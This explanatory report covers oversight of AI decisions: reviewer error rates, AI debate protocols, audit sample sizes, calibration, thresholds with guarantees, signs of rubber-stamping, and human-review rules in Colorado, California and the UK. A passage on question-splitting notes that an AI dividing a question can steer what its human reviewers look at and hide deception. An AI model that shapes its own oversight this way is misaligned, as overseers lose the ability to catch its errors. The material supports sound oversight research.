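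In a test on medical abstracts, the method estimated an AI's accuracy at 68.8 percent, close to the 70.4 percent from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues generated the replies from the answer key instead of asking specialists, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real specialists would wrongly rule an option out. The formula also gives only the system's average accuracy. To check a single case, the controller would do better to ask the specialist responsible for the option that the AI chose.

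Many decisions have several parts that must all be right. Suppose a payment depends on a legal, a tax and an engineering question, and a different specialist checks each. Ten percent of payments are wrong, each because of an error in just one part. The specialist for that part catches the error 80 percent of the time, and each specialist raises a false alarm on 10 percent of sound parts. If one flag blocks the payment, the three specialists block 27 percent of correct payments. When all three approve, the probability of an error falls from 10 to 2.4 percent, the same as after approval from one reviewer who could judge the whole payment with the same 80 and 10 percent rates. Dividing the decision lets specialists judge it, but each part still has only one reviewer, and a second opinion on every part takes three more reviewers.

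Dividing a question into parts can also hide the error. Xu and colleagues took the questions where an AI was least confident and had it split each one into parts, answer the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but did not improve it on three tasks that involved detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the AI had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of asking whether a speaker was being deceptive. A controller that lets the machine under review divide the question also lets that machine control what people look at.

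### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which one AI system defends an answer and another tries to refute it. The two systems narrow their disagreement to a question that a human judge can answer, and the judge decides only that question.

Suppose Alice gives the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps, far too many for the judge to check. She also gives the intermediate result after step 500. If the final result is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the result in the middle of that half, and they continue. After ten rounds, a single step is left, and the judge checks it. If all of Alice's results are correct, any step Bob's choices lead to will be correct too, so she wins. Arguments in words can narrow similarly. For example, a dispute over whether a company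 owes a payment may narrow to whether the date on a delivery note is before or after a deadline.

This works only if Bob can find the mistake and the judge answers the last question correctly. Experiments with people have tested much simpler versions, with mixed results. In the Google DeepMind study, one group saw the AI's argument that the sentence was accurate next to its argument that it was not. They were right 64.9 percent of the time, not significantly different from people without help. They showed no over-reliance, but Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the long texts. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and neither argument included a reply to the other.

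According to Recchia and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate beats hearing from a single AI adviser when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. They know of no published test in which human judges did better with any scalable oversight method than with a leading model that argues for the answer it thinks is right. Such a model is right most of the time, so deferring to it is much harder to beat.

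### Allowing for systematic human error

Even a well-run debate fails if the judge gets the last question wrong, and asking more people doesn't help if nearly all of them would make the same mistake. Irving has proposed a version of debate for this case. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which.

The proposal lets Bob decide where the assumed human errors fall. Before the debate, he chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If people are wrong no more often than that, Bob can mark exactly the questions they get wrong and correct the answers. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that holds up wherever the errors are.

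If Alice's case for a payment rests entirely on how people read one unusual kind of contract clause, Bob can win by marking all questions about such clauses and reversing the answers. Alice therefore needs a second argument, such as one based on the supplier's delivery records, and the two arguments together must depend on more kinds of question than Bob is allowed to mark. For the same reason, phoning the supplier is more useful than rechecking a forged invoice.

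A rule that covers every possible question would be too long to write down. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up, resetting it every time so that it can't adapt its answers to the debate. The controller also shows the copy a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy must have worked out its whole strategy in advance. The guarantee applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, and how much of it holds for real debaters is an open question.

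"A small fraction of questions" is also undefined until someone specifies which questions count. People might be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win may steer towards those questions until people are wrong about half the questions in real debates. Irving raises this problem himself. Defining the fraction over the questions that debates produce would avoid it, and the controller can observe those questions by running the trained debaters. But the controller would still have to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

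Another objection is that the rule may give Bob too much power. If he chooses which questions to mark after hearing the main question, he can use his whole allowance on that one case. All possible questions about a single supplier make up far less than 1 percent of all questions about payments, so Bob could mark them all. Alice would then lose even when she is right, unless she could prove her case without any human answers about that supplier.

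It is also unclear how to measure the error rate ε, since many of the questions have no answer key. One option is to check a sample much more thoroughly, for instance by giving teams of experts a day for each question. If the teams reviewed 300 randomly chosen questions and never overturned the ordinary reviewers' answer, the error rate would probably be below 1 percent, as long as the experts don't make the same mistakes. Another option is to set ε by trial, raising it until debates no longer produce useful results and then lowering it a little. This finds the largest error rate the procedure can tolerate, but people may be wrong more often than that.

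## Testing whether the procedure works

The error probabilities in the payments example depend on assumptions, above all that reviewers err independently and that the company knows their detection and false-alarm rates. To test these assumptions, the company has to sample finished cases and establish the right answers by a better method. Between these audits, it can watch a few figures from the controller's log for early signs of trouble.

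### What to measure

The table uses the rule that stops once flags or approvals lead by two. A payment counts as escalated if the first two reviewers disagree.

| Measure | Payments example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments let through | 5.9 per 1,000 | Audit |
| Right payments blocked | 11 per 1,000 | Audit and appeals |
| Reviews per payment | 2.49 | Log |
| Share escalated | 19.4% | Log |
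| Share of escalated verdicts that change | 83% | Log |
| Waiting time | Depends on staffing | Log |

The controller must record the verdict it would have given without escalation, so that the two verdicts can be compared. In the example, it would have blocked all 194 payments with one flag and one approval, since their error probability is 16.5 percent. Further reviews release 162 of them, and 160 of those releases are correct. If the share of changed verdicts fell to almost zero, the later reviews would be a waste of money, perhaps because reviewers can see the earlier answers and copy them. But a high share doesn't prove that escalation works, because reviewers who answered at random would change half of these verdicts.

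An average waiting time can hide the few cases that wait for weeks, so the company should also record the time within which 95 percent of cases finish.

Agreement among reviewers is easy to calculate, but it is a poor substitute for an audit because it can rise either when reviewers improve or when they stop reading the payments. Two careful reviewers in the example agree on 806 of 1,000 payments. If each approves 30 percent of payments without reading them, they agree on 834, although their detection rate falls from 80 to 56 percent. If they approve everything unread, they agree on all 1,000 and catch no errors.

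### Auditing settled cases

An audit starts with a random sample of cases that the controller has already settled. A program should draw the sample after the verdict, so that nobody knows in advance which cases will be checked again. The auditor needs a more reliable way to find the right answer than the reviewers had. For a payment, this could mean telephoning the supplier and comparing the order, the delivery note and the invoice. For other decisions, it could mean using a panel of experts who spend a day on each case, or a later outcome, such as the cancers that appear in the years after a screening. The auditor should not see the original verdict before finishing their own check.

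The sample has to include unanimous cases. Suppose again that ten of the 100 wrong payments are based on forged invoices that no reviewer spots. The controller then releases 11.4 wrong payments per 1,000. Of these, 11.1 had two approvals and no flag, so a company that audited only contested cases would miss almost all of them.

Blocked cases need their own sample because they are much rarer than released ones, and an error among them stops a good payment rather than releasing a bad one. Without forgeries, the controller blocks about 105 payments per 1,000, and roughly one in ten of those blocks is correct.

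Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor wrongly marks 1 percent of correct payments as errors and the true error rate is 0.5 percent, the measured error rate will be about 1.5 percent. A second auditor should therefore check every error the first one reports. Missed errors are harder to correct for, since nobody knows which cases to look at again.

### How many cases to audit

Suppose the company wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.5 percent of released payments are wrong. If the error rate were exactly 0.5 percent, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample would be:

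chance of no errors = (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

If 0.5 percent of approvals were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n approvals would be 0.995^n, which falls below 5 percent once n reaches 598. About 600 audited approvals without an error are therefore enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 0.5 percent. For other limits, the company can divide 3 by the limit, which gives 300 cases for 1 percent and 3,000 for 0.1 percent. An auditor who catches only 90 percent of errors would need about 665 cases instead of 600.

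The required sample grows quickly if the company wants to allow for one or two errors. The last column shows how often a good procedure, with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, would pass.

| Errors allowed in the sample | Approvals to audit | Chance that a procedure with 0.1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 75% |
| 2 | about 1,260 | 87% |

The smallest audit takes the least work, but a procedure with an error rate one fifth of the limit would still fail it almost half the time. The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it begins with 600 cases, finds an error and then extends the sample until the result looks acceptable, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

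The payments procedure would almost certainly fail an audit of 600 released payments. Even without forgeries, 0.66 percent of the payments it releases are wrong, so the audit would find no errors only about 2 percent of the time. At 1,000 payments a day, auditing one in 20 released payments would take just over 13 working days to reach 600.

These sample sizes assume that the audited cases are independent. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for use, warns against treating repeated runs of one case as separate cases, or ignoring that several cases come from the same patient or customer. Six hundred payments to 20 suppliers provide less information than 600 payments to 600 suppliers, because one supplier's invoices may all contain the same error.

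### A calibration table

An audit can also show whether the controller's error probabilities are right. The company groups audited cases with similar error probabilities, then compares each group's average probability with the share of cases that turned out to be wrong. The next table does this for the example with ten forgeries, where the controller wrongly treats reviewers' errors as independent. It shows what an audit of every payment would find on average, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

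| Answers | Controller's error probability | Payments per 1,000 | Wrong | Share actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | 0.55% | 740 | 11.1 | 1.5% |
| Three approvals, one flag | 0.97% | 131 | 0.2 | 0.17% |
| Two flags | 88% | 80 | 71 | 89% |
| Three flags, one approval | 93% | 16 | 14 | 90% |

The remaining 33 payments need six or more answers. The controller's estimates are nearly right for the payments it blocks, but off by a factor of almost three for the largest group it releases. Average calibration would not show this, because the average gap is only one percentage point.

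When errors are rare, detecting a small gap between the estimated and actual error rates requires auditing many payments. Suppose the company audits 1,000 payments with two approvals and finds 15 errors, where the controller's estimate implies an average of 5.5. If the estimate were right, fewer than one in 1,000 audits of this size would find at least 15 errors by chance. The true rate is probably between 0.8 and 2.5 percent, so the company can raise its estimate for payments with two approvals from 0.55 to 1.5 percent.

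Calibration alone doesn't make a controller useful. If 10 percent of payments were wrong, a controller that gave every payment a 10 percent probability of error would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell right payments from wrong ones.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A company can calculate the best threshold from how serious each kind of mistake is only if the error probabilities are accurate. If it doubts them, it can instead set a limit on errors and use audited cases to choose a threshold that stays within that limit.

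Suppose the error rate among released decisions must not exceed 2 percent. The company audits 1,000 cases regardless of the controller's verdict and counts how many errors each possible threshold would have let through. It then calculates an upper bound, the highest error rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence.

| Release if the error probability is below | Audited cases released | Wrong | Observed rate | Upper bound |
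|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 800 | 7 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 900 | 15 | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The company starts with the strictest threshold and moves down the table until the upper bound exceeds its limit. It keeps the last threshold that passed, here 5 percent. The 10 percent threshold also had an observed rate below the limit, but that could easily be luck. Because the company fixes the order beforehand and stops at the first failure, the chance of choosing a threshold whose true rate exceeds the limit is at most 5 percent, even though it tried several.

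*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this idea to AI models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold set in this way, the comparison goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the comparison gets no verdict. To measure confidence, a model predicts how several people with different tastes would choose, and the program checks how often those predictions agree. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80 percent agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement and still gave a verdict on almost 80 percent of the comparisons. The guarantee concerns agreement with human preferences, so it does not protect against mistakes those people share.

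A company that searches more freely, for instance by trying different formulas as well as different thresholds, needs a second sample. It chooses everything on the first sample, changes nothing afterwards and tests the result on cases it has not used. Chatrath and colleagues did this with 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each of 16 AI systems answered all the questions and stated its confidence. The controller would accept confident answers and send the others to a clinician. The share of right answers is then:

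reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The target was 76 percent reliability. Chatrath and colleagues used the first 375 cases to choose the threshold that needed the fewest reviews while reaching 81 percent, leaving a five-point margin. On the other 375 cases, a system qualified only if the lower bound on its reliability, at 95 percent confidence, was at least 76 percent.

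| System | Right without review | Sent to review | Reliability on new cases | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 68 percent of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60 percent for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 appeared to need the least human work but failed the test. To pass, it would have needed a larger margin and human review of 32 percent of cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and it met the target only when every case was reviewed.

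Across all the targets Chatrath and colleagues tried, 95 percent of the chosen thresholds passed on new cases with the five-point margin, but only 46 percent would have passed without it. A threshold that just meets its target on the cases used to choose it will often miss that target on new cases.

The guarantee depends on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that reviewers would get 90 percent of the referred cases right. No clinician reviewed those cases. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got 68 percent right, but GPT-5.4 would need 81 percent. Reviewers can easily fall short of that on the cases a machine finds hard, as the raters did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. A company should therefore audit the reviewed cases separately and use the lower bound on its reviewers' accuracy instead of an assumed figure.

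A guarantee of this kind also holds only on average. If 2 percent of released payments may be wrong, all the wrong ones could be payments over a million. A company that cares about errors in these large payments needs a separate error limit and sample for them.

### Signs of failure

A procedure that passed its audit in January can be failing by June. Most failures leave signs in the log before the next audit, but the same sign can have more than one cause, so the company also needs a way to confirm each possible cause.

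| Failure | Early sign | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | Shorter reviews, fewer flags | Reviewers approve more planted errors |
| Fatigue | Fewer flags late in a shift | Planted errors get through more often late in a shift |
| Growing queue | Longer waits, missed deadlines | More reviews needed each day than reviewers complete |
| Changed machine or case mix | More or fewer flags | Fresh audit of recent cases |
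| Rules relaxed under load | More releases after a single approval | Separate audits of busy and quiet days |

**Rubber-stamping.** A payments reviewer who approves 30 percent of payments unread flags 119 per 1,000 instead of 170. The company might welcome this, because the machine could have improved. It can estimate the base error rate from the share of flags:

base error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

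For a careful reviewer, this calculation gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 10 percent, which is the machine's true error rate. For a careless reviewer, it gives 2.7 percent, about a quarter of the true rate. Test items with planted errors reveal the difference between the reviewers, because the careful one catches about 40 out of 50 and the careless one about 28.

Reviewers often seem to approve a large share of errors. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, users with ordinary approval prompts let through 55 and 40 percent, respectively, of the actions they should have stopped.

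Review times are weaker evidence. Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study spent less time on examinations that the AI had labelled normal, which may have been partly a sensible use of time and partly excessive trust in the label. A company can compare each reviewer's times with their earlier times on similar cases, and look for approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have opened the invoice.

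An average catch rate can hide large changes within a day as reviewers tire. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of wrong payments in the morning and 70 percent in the evening, with the usual false-alarm rate. After two approvals, the probability that a payment is wrong is 0.14 percent in the morning and 1.2 percent in the evening, but a controller that uses the 80 percent average calculates 0.55 percent for both. To measure the effect, the company should spread planted errors randomly over the shift and assign real cases in random order. Otherwise, a run of hard cases in the evening could be mistaken for fatigue. If fatigue matters, the controller can give the second review of an evening payment to someone who has just started work.

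A review queue can grow because reviewers become stricter, even if they work as fast as before. In the example, 1,000 payments a day need about 2,490 reviews, so a team that can do 2,600 has some time to spare. If reviewers become slightly stricter and their false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, more payments get split votes and the daily need rises to about 2,710 reviews. The queue then grows by 110 reviews a day, and after 20 working days the team is almost a full day behind. Individual review times would not reveal the cause, but the share of escalated cases would, because it rises from 19 to 26 percent.

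**A changed machine or case mix.** If a new version of the payments system doubles the base error rate to 20 percent, a reviewer flags 240 payments per 1,000 instead of 170. A rise this large stands out within a day. But if the new errors look right to everyone, flags don't increase, and only an audit can find the errors. The heart-sound experiment showed that reviewers may not report even a severe deterioration.

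Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change according to how much testing each requires:

- If only the target, the costs or the assumed accuracy of reviewers changes, the company can recalculate the threshold from its existing records.
- If the definition of a right answer changes, it can mark the old answers again, provided the records contain everything the new definition needs.
- If the AI system, its tools or the kind of case changes, the system has to do the work again and pass a new test.

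To tell these apart later, the company needs to store the version of the machine, the threshold and the definition of a right answer with every case.

When the queue is long, a manager may let payments through after one approval. On those days, 2.4 percent of released payments are wrong instead of 0.66 percent, but the monthly average may barely change if such days are rare. The log should record which stopping rule applied to each case and who changed the rule. Random audits will include few payments from these days, so the company should audit extra ones and give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

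### Legal proof that review is real

Authorities have started asking for evidence that people who review automated decisions exercise judgment. Colorado has the most detailed requirements. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the state's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It regulates technology that companies use to "materially influence" consequential decisions, and the Attorney General must write rules to clarify the law.

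The Attorney General adopted these rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the passages that matter for hiring. Under Rule 6.2, a score, rank or recommendation about a person is presumed to be a material influence if the employer looks at it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption only with evidence. Rule 6.3 covers a hiring manager who interviews candidates, reads their work samples and sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on the AI's list cannot rebut it.

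Evidence that helps the employer includes:

- an independent review of substantial information other than the AI's output
- enough time to carry it out
- the authority and expertise to do so
- a decision that went against the AI's output

A controller's log could supply much of this evidence if it recorded which documents a reviewer opened, for how long, and what the reviewer answered before seeing the machine's decision. Disagreement with the machine is harder to interpret, because reviewers have few reasons to overrule a good machine, and an employer could produce disagreements by overruling it at random. Planting errors in the machine's decisions would be more convincing, because it would show whether reviewers disagree when they should.

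A rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to complete the review. AI may not assist in the review, so the employer needs reviewers who can judge the case without it, and should measure how often they catch errors without the tool.

Rebutting the presumption means the law's requirements for such tools do not apply to the decision, but it does not settle whether the employer discriminated. Staney notes that the rules were not yet final on 3 December 2026 and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

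California uses a shorter test. According to Thompson Coburn's *California's ADMT Rules Under the CCPA*, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which draws on ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. The committee's summary of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), rejects the "mere presence" of a human in the loop as proof of meaningful involvement and calls for stronger data protection rules. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, explains that the committee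 wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

The committee can only recommend changes, and the government's deadline for a response has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. But the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, already says that meaningful human involvement in recruitment must cover every candidate, not just those with high scores, and that helping to design the scoring model doesn't count as such involvement.

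The ICO's point also applies to audits. An employer that interviews only the candidates its AI ranks highly can find out which of them are unsuitable, but not which rejected candidates would have been good. To estimate how often the AI rejects good candidates, the employer has to assess a random sample of rejected candidates as thoroughly as the others.
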